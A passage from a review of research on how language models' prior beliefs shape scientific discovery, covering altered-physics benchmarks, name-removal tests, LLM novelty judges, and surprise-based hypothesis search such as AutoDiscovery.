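The models could find the important result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it, as long as they were told what results to expect from each fault. When they had to work out those predictions themselves, their accuracy fell sharply. They almost always picked one of the two faults, so guessing would have been right about half the time, and the weakest model did no better than that.

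Diagnosing the fault from the evidence required predicting the effect of each possible fault, but the agents did not know how the genes were connected or the equation that governed their activity. Another program, which had the equation but not the connections, tested every gene systematically and still scored only 10% on diagnosis. The task is therefore hard partly for reasons that are not specific to language models.

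Agents correctly diagnosed the faulty gene in 71% of sessions in which they both increased and decreased its activity, compared with 4% of sessions in which they changed it in only one direction. Testing both ways may make the cause easier to recognize. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it both ways, so these figures do not show that doing so would help every agent.

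The models also had trouble with uninformative results. When two possible faults would produce almost the same result, the models recognized only 30 to 53% of the time that the result could not tell them apart. In a related test, they changed their hypothesis after such a result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, so a model can also give up a belief too readily.

### Which of these failures come from the prior

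An agent can miss a surprising explanation in three ways, each with a different cause: it may never run the experiment that would reveal the explanation, it may ignore the result, or it may be unable to work out what the explanation predicts.

Models struggle with predictions mainly because their reasoning is limited. The genes in the simulated organisms had invented names, so the models had no priors about them. In a related experiment, Gogleva and colleagues found that using real human gene names instead of invented ones made no difference. In real research, this weakness may still affect surprising hypotheses more, because a model can often recall the effects of a familiar cause from published work but has to work out the effects of a cause that nobody has studied.

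The preference for tests compatible with the current hypothesis does not depend on scientific beliefs, since it also appears with arbitrary rules about numbers. However, it protects whatever the model believed first. Suppose a model favors a well-known explanation and runs only experiments for which a surprising rival predicts the same outcome. Every result will have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two, so these experiments can't overcome the rival's low prior, although experiments for which the two predict different outcomes could.

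The prior's effect is clearest in the gene screens, where models given no results kept most of their advantage over random choice. Hiding the gene names could not easily show how much better the models would use results without the prior. A model needs to recognize a gene to infer from its result which other genes to try, so hiding the names would remove both the prior and much of the value of the feedback.

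Several of these experiments use made-up names, like the aliases in causal discovery, so they don't show what happens when a result contradicts something the models have learned from thousands of texts. Simulated worlds with altered physics are meant to create that situation.

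## Finding unfamiliar laws and unexpected patterns in data

A language model that has read many physics textbooks has a strong prior about gravity. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies is:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies, and G is a constant. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) asked models to discover the laws of simulated worlds with altered versions of equations like this one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a world where the exponent is 1.5 instead of 2.

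### How a changed law separates discovery from recall

Suppose an agent measures a force of 100 at a distance of 1. Either law can fit this result with a suitable value of G, but the two laws predict different forces at other distances:

| Distance | Force with exponent 2 | Force with exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

Doubling the distance divides the force by 4 under the textbook law, but only by about 2.8 under the altered one. If each measurement has a random error of about 5%, measuring a force of 35.4 at a distance of 2 favors the altered law by a likelihood ratio of more than 100,000. An agent that started out nearly certain of the textbook law could still identify the altered one from two measurements.

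But it has to choose the right measurements. At a distance of 1.1, a result of 86.7 would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25. Changing one of the masses would not help determine the exponent, because both laws predict the same effect.

In an ordinary physics problem, a correct answer could come from the data or from memory. In the altered world, memory gives the wrong exponent, so an agent that reports 1.5 probably learned it from the data. Knowing physics still helps the agent guess that the force depends on the masses and on some power of the distance.

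NewtonBench has 324 tasks, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. Each set of 27 combines three levels of difficulty for the equation, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains that the altered laws keep their units consistent, so an agent cannot spot the change by checking units. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and that slight noise in the measurements halved their performance. Those models are now old, but *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026) still uses the tasks.

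### Worlds with hidden structure

Wiemann and colleagues argue that a test that changes an exponent leaves out much of the work of discovery, because the agent already knows which quantities matter. They built 22 simulated worlds with stranger physics. In one, the force between particles regularly switches between attraction and repulsion. In another, invisible bodies pull on the visible ones, as dark matter does.

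An agent had up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it chose where to release particles, how fast they moved and when to measure them. It then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted the particles' motion. To pass, the agent needed a program that predicted new trajectories accurately and an explanation that scored at least 9 out of 10 when another language model graded it against experts' criteria.

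| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Four of the other five models passed none. The prompt warned all of them that the laws might differ from those of the real universe, so the low scores don't simply reflect an assumption that physics was normal.

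Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 read the records of 50 runs in which Opus or GPT-5.5 had made inaccurate predictions. Opus judged that the main problem in 15 runs was that the agent failed to consider the right kind of law. In 10 it was that the agent's program mishandled close encounters between particles, and in 9 it was that the agent had not run experiments that could distinguish rival explanations. These counts are rough, since when Opus classified the same runs by the stage of reasoning at which they failed, it attributed only 8 to never considering the right kind of law.

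A model can also miss the right law without falling back on a familiar one, and Wiemann and colleagues did not count how often it fell back. They print eleven sample answers, and the eight unsuccessful ones seem to include both kinds of error. One gave an inverse-square law with friction in a world where the force changes form with distance. Another described ordinary two-dimensional gravity and missed a steady drift that affected everything. Others proposed laws that no textbook would suggest for the situation, such as a uniform push away from the center.

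An eighth answer shows how hard such tests are to score. Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square law, and the judge gave it half marks for missing the unusual equation that governed the world. But the law's predictions were almost perfect, and one version of that equation does produce an inverse-square force in two dimensions, so the familiar answer may have been right.

In some runs, the agent had evidence of something unexpected and explained it away. In the world with invisible bodies, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible bodies could produce, but attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 proposed hidden bodies in any run. In a world with three kinds of particle, Opus worked out from the data in two runs that the particles exerted forces of different strengths, then discarded the idea as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern).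 Opus classified 4 of its own 30 failures as mainly of this type, and none of GPT-5.5's 20.

An early guess could also lead to experiments that hid the answer. In one run in the world with the alternating force, Opus detected that the particles' speeds rose and fell, measured them for longer and found the cycle. In another run, it guessed from the first moments of motion that the force was constant over time. It then measured over even shorter periods, in which the alternation was invisible, and confidently submitted the wrong law. Its guess was a force proportional to 1/r, so it made this mistake without reverting to Newton's inverse-square law.

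### New terms in published formulas

In the study of real and parallel worlds, Huang and colleagues started from current research instead of textbook physics. They collected 118 problems in six disciplines, each with data and at least one published formula. They then used the problems in two ways:

- In the real worlds, a model received existing data and tried to find a formula that predicted new observations better than the published ones.
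- In the parallel worlds, the researchers changed the structure of a published formula, for example by adding a term for how earthquake shaking fades with distance. The model had to recover the new formula by running simulated experiments.

Before showing 14 models any data, Huang and colleagues tested whether each could write the published formula for a problem from a list of its variables. All 14 could do so for 11 problems, and none could for 46. This let the researchers compare discovery on formulas the models could and couldn't already write.

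| Average result in the parallel worlds | All models remembered the formula | No model remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered at least the published part | 92% | 61% |
| Recovered the complete altered formula | 12–13% | 12–13% |

The models' memory helped them recover the published part of an altered formula but did not raise their success rate on the whole formula. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a substance absorbs, all 14 models recovered the published form, but none found the complete altered version.

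A strong prior did not obviously prevent discovery either, since the models recovered the whole formula at least as often when they knew the original. But among runs that recovered the published part, about one in seven went on to find the rest when the formula was familiar, compared with about one in five when it was not. Models may be more willing to stop once they recognize a formula, but only 11 problems were familiar to every model, and the additions to those formulas may have been harder to detect.

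Results also varied widely around the average. GPT-6 recovered the complete formula in 42% of all the parallel worlds and in 39% of those where no model recalled the original, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered it. Stronger models are evidently better at finding structure that they could not have memorized.

In the real worlds, models beat the best published formula on 12% of the problems where all of them remembered it and on 36% of those where none did. When they remembered it, their formulas often did about as well as the published one, which suggests that many models had reproduced it. Well-known formulas may also be well known because they are hard to improve.

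A formula that fits the data better is not necessarily a better law. On a problem in nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance (a peak at a particular energy) that does not exist. Knowledge of what is physically plausible would have been a reason to reject the formula.

### Good candidates that models do not submit

An agent in the study often tried several formulas before choosing one. Huang and colleagues scored every working formula from the runs on 66 of the real-world problems, using data the agent had not seen. Several weaker models had found formulas about as good as those of the leading models, but they submitted worse ones.

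A score of 0.5 means a formula is as accurate as the best published one, and 1 means it is perfect. The formulas GPT-5.4-mini submitted scored 0.14 lower on average than the best ones it had tried. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04.

These gaps somewhat exaggerate the problem. The researchers picked the best formula with hindsight, and when an agent tries many formulas, one may do well on the unseen data by luck. They also compared formulas only on accuracy, so an agent may sometimes have rejected the most accurate one because it made no physical sense.

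A second experiment scored answers on scientific validity as well as accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini solved each problem several times and then chose among its own answers. In 60% of cases, another answer in the group was at least as good as the chosen one on both measures and better on one of them. Raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 improved the best available scores by about 5 percentage points on each measure, but improved the scores of the chosen answers by less than 2 points.

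Weaker models would therefore see limited benefits from proposing more laws unless they also became better at recognizing good ones. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the models passed over good laws because those laws looked unfamiliar, so the cause could be poor judgment of any kind.

### Equations without their names

In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a name-removal test, like those for choosing variables, on ODEBench. ODEBench contains 63 systems of equations that describe how quantities such as a pendulum's angle or the number of infected people change over time. Many of the systems come from a standard textbook.

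Over 100 rounds, Qwen3-32B received its best equation so far, with the size of that equation's error, and generated new equations to improve on it. It recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly with the original names and descriptions, but 2 after Abhyankar and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as x₀ and x₁.

The numerical data stayed the same, so most of the answers must have come from the names. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute the difference to memory of known equations. Some of the difference may come from more general knowledge, since the word "pendulum" suggests a sine function even to someone who cannot recall the exact equation.

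The drop does not by itself show that the model is unable to discover equations. It shows that the 17 successes were poor evidence of discovery, and that this model did badly without names when it had to write complete equations itself. The same model was part of a much more successful search when it had a smaller job. LLM-ACES works as follows:

1. The language model proposes sets of mathematical operations that the equations might contain, such as multiplication and sine.
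2. A standard equation-search program finds the best equations it can with each set.
3. The system looks for starting conditions from which these equations predict very different outcomes, and runs a simulated experiment there.
4. The model sees which equations did well and badly, then proposes new sets of operations.

On the systems without names, this method found the correct form of 69.2% of the equations with Qwen3-32B and 70.8% with GPT-4o-mini. These figures are not directly comparable with 2 out of 63, because they score each equation in a system separately and ignore the coefficients' values. Most of this performance did not depend on the language model. The same equation-search program reached 62.3% without one when a statistical method chose its experiments. In a separate test on 30 systems, LLM-ACES recovered 26, compared with 23 when a simple statistical rule replaced the language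 model.

Choosing experiments on which the candidate equations disagree also counteracts confirmation bias, because at least one of the equations has to be wrong. In the gravity example, it would lead an agent to measure the force at a distance of 2 or 4 instead of 1.1. When Abhyankar and colleagues chose experiments at random, the method recovered 23 of the 30 systems. However, disagreement can only expose differences among the equations already proposed, so if they all leave out the same hidden influence, they may agree on the wrong prediction.

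### A gorilla in the data

In all of these experiments, someone asked the model to find a law. But unexpected discoveries often begin when a researcher notices something odd while looking for something else.

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether having a specific question makes people less likely to notice unexpected patterns in data. They gave students in a statistics course invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a gorilla waving. One group of students had to consider three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and say what else they could conclude. The other group was free to draw any conclusions from the data.

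Students without a hypothesis were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (P = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in probability when an outcome is common. For example, if 25% of the students with a hypothesis found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of those without one did, roughly two and a half times the rate. With only 33 students, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

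Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that nobody can explore data without expectations. Even choosing a certain kind of plot reflects an idea of what might matter. They also argued that the gorilla was a poor model of a scientific discovery, because everyone recognizes a gorilla, while a new finding may mean nothing to someone without a theory that makes it important. They considered a gorilla in health data as irrelevant as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. In their view, the experimenters had acted like magicians, distracting the students and then revealing what they had missed.

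In *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher replied that they wanted to know whether a hypothesis would distract students. The gorilla only showed whether students had plotted the data, an early step that can also reveal clusters, outliers and differences between groups. They agreed that exploration needs background knowledge, but reserved the word "hypothesis" for an idea that someone sets out to test.

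The reply answers the charge of trickery but also limits what the experiment shows. The experiment suggests that a specific task can keep people from taking a basic look at their data. It gives little evidence about whether they would recognize an unfamiliar pattern if they saw one. The objection about expectations still matters for language models, because a model keeps its prior even when the prompt contains no hypothesis.

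In an informal test in February 2025, described in *Your AI can't see gorillas*, Gohel gave the same data to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only the open-ended instructions. Both models drew the scatter plot and then described averages and correlations. Neither mentioned a gorilla, even after Gohel uploaded an image of the plot and asked about it. ChatGPT called the plot an artistic pattern. Claude noticed curves and bands and concluded that the data were probably artificial.

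Claude's conclusion was correct and more useful to a health researcher than the word "gorilla" would have been, but it came only after repeated prompting. The models plotted the data, which was the step Yanai and Lercher wanted to measure, but they seem not to have examined the plot. This was one conversation with each of two models that are now well out of date, so it is mainly of historical interest. Gohel also did not try the version with hypotheses, so the conversations cannot show whether a hypothesis distracts a model.

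### Exploring without a question

In October 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues published a much larger test of unprompted discovery, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They placed 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes. The models could push, throw and hold the objects, or build measuring instruments. The researchers prompted them to explore freely and report what they learned, without mentioning that the physics might be unusual.

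The room had 15 versions, one with ordinary physics and the others each with a single altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. To count as a discovery, a report had to identify the law correctly, including when it applied, and support all its claims with experiments.

GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered rooms (16.7%). The other 11 models made none, partly because the standard of evidence was strict. Claude Opus 5 also identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on supporting evidence. GPT-6-Astra's reports passed that check 97.6% of the time, but most described only part of the law. In one run, for example, it correctly reported that two red balls attracted each other but did not establish how the attraction changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

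The models did not always investigate when they noticed something odd. In one room, an invisible force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing an object temporarily switched the force off. GPT-6-Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself, postponed the collision test it had planned and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its original plan. Yang and colleagues do not report how often this happened across all runs.

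When GPT-6-Astra was told that the room might have unusual laws and was given a clue, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Not knowing what to look for therefore explains some of its failures, but even with this help it failed in more than 70% of runs. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. When it could not build instruments, its discovery rate fell to 4.8%.

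There were no human participants, so it is unclear how many of the laws a curious person would have found in the same room.

The room with ordinary physics tested for the opposite error. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on it, either for claiming an altered law that did not exist or for explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, pushed a ball equally hard on different parts of the floor and concluded that a gray tile had less friction because the ball traveled farther there. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could have produced the same result.

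## Ranking ideas by quality and by surprise

A search usually produces more ideas than anyone can follow up, so many systems use a language model to rank them, although models have often chosen badly among physical laws they had proposed themselves. A ranking can use the model's prior to favor the ideas the model rates highest or, conversely, to favor results that are unlikely under that prior.

### Models as judges

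Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate hypotheses using the same instructions and nine-point scale they had given to thousands of scientists. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on novelty, feasibility or any other quality, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

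The judges also rated language models' hypotheses as more novel than the papers' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average score of 7.30 and the papers' hypotheses 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists in the survey rated only the models' hypotheses, so this difference alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a mistake. Experts and models compared research questions in 50 cases. The experts judged the questions by the papers' authors to be less obvious than the best of five questions by GPT-5.5, while the models judged the reverse. The experts often described the model-written questions as small changes to an earlier paper. A simple measure of similarity would not have caught this, because the authors' questions were closer in meaning to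 the earlier papers.

Scores that bunch in the middle are a particular problem when the goal is to find unusual ideas. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, asked six models to rate the novelty of machine-learning ideas from 1 to 5 and compared the results with human scores. Five of the six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, correctly identified no ideas in the highest or lowest category. A search that kept only the ideas that one of these five models scored 5 would have found none of the most novel ones.

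The models' written explanations still covered 61 to 80% of the points human experts made, so much of the problem lay in turning reasons into a score. Schopf and colleagues trained a small program to predict the score from the internal activity of open models at the end of their reasoning. It did 22% better than the best alternative and identified some of the extreme cases, but was wrong most of the time.

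A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the request. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) showed six models pairs of ideas and asked which idea in each pair was more novel. One came from a highly rated conference paper that reviewers had praised for its originality. The other came from a paper they had criticized as unoriginal, or from a simple request to an older model. Telling a judge that reviewers had found only one of the ideas novel, without revealing which, could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. This helped some judges and hurt others. Giving the judges related papers to read, or more time to reason, helped little.

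More recent judges agree better with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 ideas for AI research on six qualities. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another's, and GPT-6 Astra's had an average correlation of 0.59 with theirs. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. The experts' limited agreement with one another also suggests that 0.35 is less bad than it sounds. However, GPT-6 Astra had written all 72 ideas, so the comparison could not show whether it would favor a model's ideas over a person's.

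### Learning from scientists' preferences

Training a judge on scientists' ratings can improve it, but it also adds a human preference for the familiar to the language model's own. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer safe ideas. In a statistical model of how willing they were to pursue a hypothesis, its probability of being true had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.12 for its novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they considered these less novel. These preferences may be sensible for someone with a limited budget.

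Bao and colleagues trained a reward model, a program that scores ideas by human preferences, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. In 69% of biology pairs, it correctly predicted which hypothesis the scientist would rate as more novel, and in 67%, which they would rate as more probable. For comparison, independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though that is a different task.

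The training data included ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, but not scientists' willingness to pursue an idea. A user could therefore rank by novelty alone. Ranking by feasibility or probability would tend to favor familiar ideas, because scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own higher on both.

### Ranking by how predictable a hypothesis is

A language model can rank hypotheses without giving an opinion. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used the approach with which Luo and colleagues had tested predictions in neuroscience: they measured how well a model predicted the text. Their main score was:

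score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or part of a word in the hypothesis, given the background and research question. A lower score means the text was easier to predict.

For each of 1,323 papers, the models had to pick out the published hypothesis from a list of 16. Random guessing would succeed 6% of the time. Seven open models ranked the published hypothesis first in 33.0% of cases, averaged across this score and a variant of it. GPT-5, which was asked to judge the whole list at once, did so in 16.6%. The best of the 14 combinations of model and score reached 53.1%, but Rajwal and colleagues selected it after seeing the results.

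The target in this test was the hypothesis that experts had pursued, so a high score shows that a model can recognize what researchers chose to study and publish, but not that it can recognize a good idea they overlooked. The experts' text may also have been more fluent than the alternatives, as Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge. A more fundamental problem is that the method ranks a hypothesis lower the less the model expects it, so it will put a true hypothesis last if it is surprising enough.

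### Correlations the model did not expect

If a model's prior reflects what is already well known, a result that contradicts it may be worth a closer look.

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, applied this idea to correlations between columns of data. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the names and descriptions of two variables and predicts their correlation, from −1 to 1, without seeing the data.
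2. A program reads the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the different numbers it could have written.
3. The program spreads each number's probability over nearby values with a bell curve, because the model tends to be too confident.
4. It looks up the height of the resulting curve at the correlation in the data. The lower the curve, the more surprising the correlation.

Suppose the model predicts a correlation of 0.7 between daily temperature and ice cream sales, and the data show 0.8. Suppose it also predicts 0.5 between household income and house prices, and the data show −0.2. If the model puts all its probability on those predictions and the method spreads it out by the standard amount, the probability density is 1.25 at the first result and 0.24 at the second. A model with no expectations would have a density of 0.5 everywhere. The program would therefore flag the result about house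 prices.

Gong and Castro Fernandez tested the predictions on 2,096 pairs of variables. The model predicted the direction of the correlation correctly for 78.8% of them, with an average error of 0.26. The ranges that should have contained 95% of the true correlations contained 89.2%. The ranges from similar methods without the correction for overconfidence contained only 49 to 60%, and would have flagged many ordinary results as surprising.

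They then tried the method on public data from Chicago. Experts had picked 15 interesting correlations from a much larger set, and the researchers mixed these with 100 others chosen at random. Eight of the ten correlations that the method ranked as most surprising were among the experts' 15. Ranking by strength put none of the experts' choices in the top 15, because the strongest correlations were often trivial, such as those between values of the same quantity in two different years.

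In practice, an analyst would have to search the full set of 40,538 correlations. Two of the 100 random correlations ranked in the top ten. If that rate held, about 800 in the full set would look equally surprising, while the experts had picked only 15. Four of those 15 also supported the same idea, that bike stations are more common in wealthier areas, which interested the experts but wasn't new, since other researchers had already studied it.

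### AutoDiscovery

The Chicago analysis began with a complete list of correlations. In Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, the language model also proposes the hypotheses, and surprise determines where it looks next. Nobody gives the system a research question. It receives a dataset and repeats these steps:

1. The model proposes an experiment and a hypothesis about its result.
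2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the yes answers.
3. Other agents write and run code to test the hypothesis on the data.
4. The system shows the model the result and asks another 30 times.
5. It combines both sets of answers and rewards the search if the model's belief has changed enough.

If *n* is the number of times the system asks, *a* the number of yes answers before the test and *b* the number after it, then:

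belief before = (1 + a) / (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + a + b) / (2 + 2n)

Suppose the model outputs "yes" 24 times out of 30 before the test and 3 times out of 30 after it. Its belief falls from 25/32, or 0.78, to 28/62, or 0.45.

Bayesian surprise is the size of such a change in belief. Agarwal and colleagues represent each belief as a curve over all possible probabilities θ, which is narrower when there are more answers, and measure how far the second curve has moved from the first:

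Bayesian surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

In the original version, the search received a reward only if the belief also reached or crossed 0.5. These invented cases show the effect of that rule:

| Yes answers before | Yes answers after | Change in belief | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.1 | No |
| 24 | 9 | 0.78 → 0.55 | 4.0 | No |
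| 24 | 3 | 0.78 → 0.45 | 7.6 | Yes |
| 30 | 3 | 0.97 → 0.55 | 16.1 | No |
| 30 | 0 | 0.97 → 0.50 | 19.0 | Yes |

In the fourth case, the model's answers all agree before it sees the result and nearly all change afterward, yet the result earns no reward. The rule was therefore least likely to reward results that contradicted the model's firmest beliefs. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the rule with a reward that grows with the size of the change.

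The rewards guide a tree search. Each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones, so the hypotheses form branches. The system chooses which branch to extend by giving each a priority:

priority = surprises in the branch / visits to the branch + C × √(2 × ln(visits to its parent) / visits to the branch)

The first part favors branches that have produced many surprises. The second favors branches the system has rarely tried, and the constant C sets the balance between the two parts.

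With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search strategies. The researchers also showed a sample of hypotheses to people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field. About two thirds of the findings that counted as surprising in the search also surprised these people. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, only 11% surprised them. Rewarding hypotheses rated as interesting or useful gave 15% and 21%. Comparing the model's answers before and after a test evidently predicted human surprise much better than using its ratings.

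### When a model gives up a belief too easily

Agarwal and colleagues calculate the final belief with a formula because they found that the model did not combine old and new information well. GPT-4o initially gave a belief of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements, its belief fell to 0.51, about where it would be with no prior belief. The formula gave 0.74, which is roughly what it produces if all 30 of the model's answers are yes before the evidence and 15 are yes after it.

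The 0.74 figure is debatable. If the statements on each side were equally strong, the combined evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and Bayes' rule would leave the belief at 0.96. The formula gives a lower figure because it treats the 30 later answers as 30 new observations, half of them against the hypothesis. By either standard, the model gave too little weight to its prior.

This is evidence that models do not always hold to their priors. In Ma and colleagues' soil experiment, predictions followed the variables' names rather than the data, but GPT-4o abandoned a much better supported belief after reading evidence that was only balanced. When Gong and Castro Fernandez described imaginary worlds in which familiar relationships were reversed, GPT-4o predicted the reversed direction for 80 of 84 pairs of variables.

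One possible explanation is the form of the evidence. The soil examples were numbers, and the model had to infer that they conflicted with the names. The statements about health and the descriptions of imaginary worlds were in plain language, and a model trained to follow instructions may simply accept such text. The lifespan example is a single test of an older model, so it cannot show how common this behavior is. But it does show that a model's belief can change a lot without strong evidence.

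### Beliefs that change as findings accumulate

The original AutoDiscovery judged every hypothesis against the model's initial beliefs, even after hundreds of tests. If it found that wealthy districts have unexpectedly few bike stations, it might then test districts with high house prices, find the same thing and count it as a second surprise, although the first result had made the second likely.

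Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues tried to correct this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (June 2026). They showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its initial belief about a new one. The number of surprises fell by about 37% on net. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones appeared where earlier findings had misled the model.

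The researchers also asked experts in neuroscience and social science whether earlier results would have been informative about hypotheses that had surprised the model. The experts said yes for 13 of 44 neuroscience hypotheses (30%) and 8 of 32 social science hypotheses (25%). Both shares are smaller than the share of hypotheses that stopped surprising the model. The small samples and the difference in questions may explain the gap, but the model may also have given the earlier findings too much weight, as GPT-4o did with the statements about health.

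Changing the reward to use the updated beliefs made almost no difference to how many of these genuine surprises the search found. The system still picked at random from the hypotheses it had waiting in each branch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it picked them:

- It skipped a hypothesis if earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
- Among the rest, it chose the one least similar in meaning to what it had already tested.
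- It removed near-duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

Together these changes produced 30.6% more surprises, or about 41 more in each run of 500 tests. About half of the gain came from removing duplicates. The team measured the improvement using a language model's beliefs and did not ask people whether the extra findings surprised them.

Skipping hypotheses in this way is a filter, because the system never tests them. It saves money when earlier findings point to the right answer, as they usually do. But when they point to the wrong one, the system misses a result that would have contradicted both those findings and the model's new expectation. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look.

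### What a surprise can mean

A result can surprise a model because the model knows too little. When Gong and Castro Fernandez gave GPT-4o 50 pairs of variables with random strings for names, it predicted a correlation of exactly zero every time. If it puts all its probability on zero and the data show 0.9, the height of the curve is only 0.08. The result would rank as far more surprising than the one about house prices, even if any specialist could have explained it. The February 2026 version of AutoDiscovery lets the model answer that it cannot comment, which helps separate ignorance from a firm expectation.

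Gong and Castro Fernandez point out that a model's extensive knowledge may also lead it to label a correlation obvious when the experts reading the list would find it new and useful.

Errors in the data can also produce surprising results. If a hospital records missing ages as 999, age may appear strangely related to almost everything. The Chicago correlations came from tables that a program had joined and averaged automatically, and either step could create a false pattern. Agarwal and colleagues warn that AutoDiscovery's agents occasionally used variables that were not in the dataset.

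Even with clean data and correct code, surprising results are more likely to be false than expected ones. With Pauker's likelihood ratio of 16, a significant result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 94%, but from 5% to only 46%. If the model's prior is informative, sorting significant findings by surprise therefore puts the least reliable ones at the top. AutoDiscovery also runs hundreds of tests on the same data, so some will produce false positives by chance. It therefore makes sense to test a surprising result on new data before believing it.

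Most surprises in AutoDiscovery were hypotheses that the model predicted would hold but the data did not support. Language models rarely propose that an effect is absent, but a search like this can still reach that conclusion by testing effects the model predicts. The conclusion may be wrong, because a small dataset can fail to show an effect that exists.

This pattern also arises because the model writes the hypotheses. AutoDiscovery has the model predict the result of each experiment, so it tests many relationships that the model rates as likely. The reward can pick out the predictions that fail, but it can't reward a relationship that the model never proposed. Building on earlier surprises may lead the search further from its starting point, but the same model still proposes each step.

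An ordinary program can make the list instead. Agarwal and colleagues built one that ran simple analyses, such as correlations, on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes. They then used a language model to put the results into words and recorded its beliefs about them. After removing duplicates, they had an average of 109 surprises. The analyses were shallow, and people had to adjust the program for each dataset. They suggest using such a program for the first pass and leaving more complex hypotheses to the language model.

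## AI discoveries that contradicted expert belief

The strongest evidence against the worry that language-model priors steer discovery toward conventional wisdom comes from mathematics. A program can check a mathematical proof no matter how unlikely the result seemed. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. In a few of the papers, the model proved the opposite of what most specialists believed.

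### Multiplying faster than experts thought possible

The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about n² steps. According to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026), mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that achieves this.

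| Method | Growth in steps | Two million-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| School method | n² | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 1960 method | n^1.585 | about 3,200,000,000 |
| 2019 method | n log n | about 20,000,000 |

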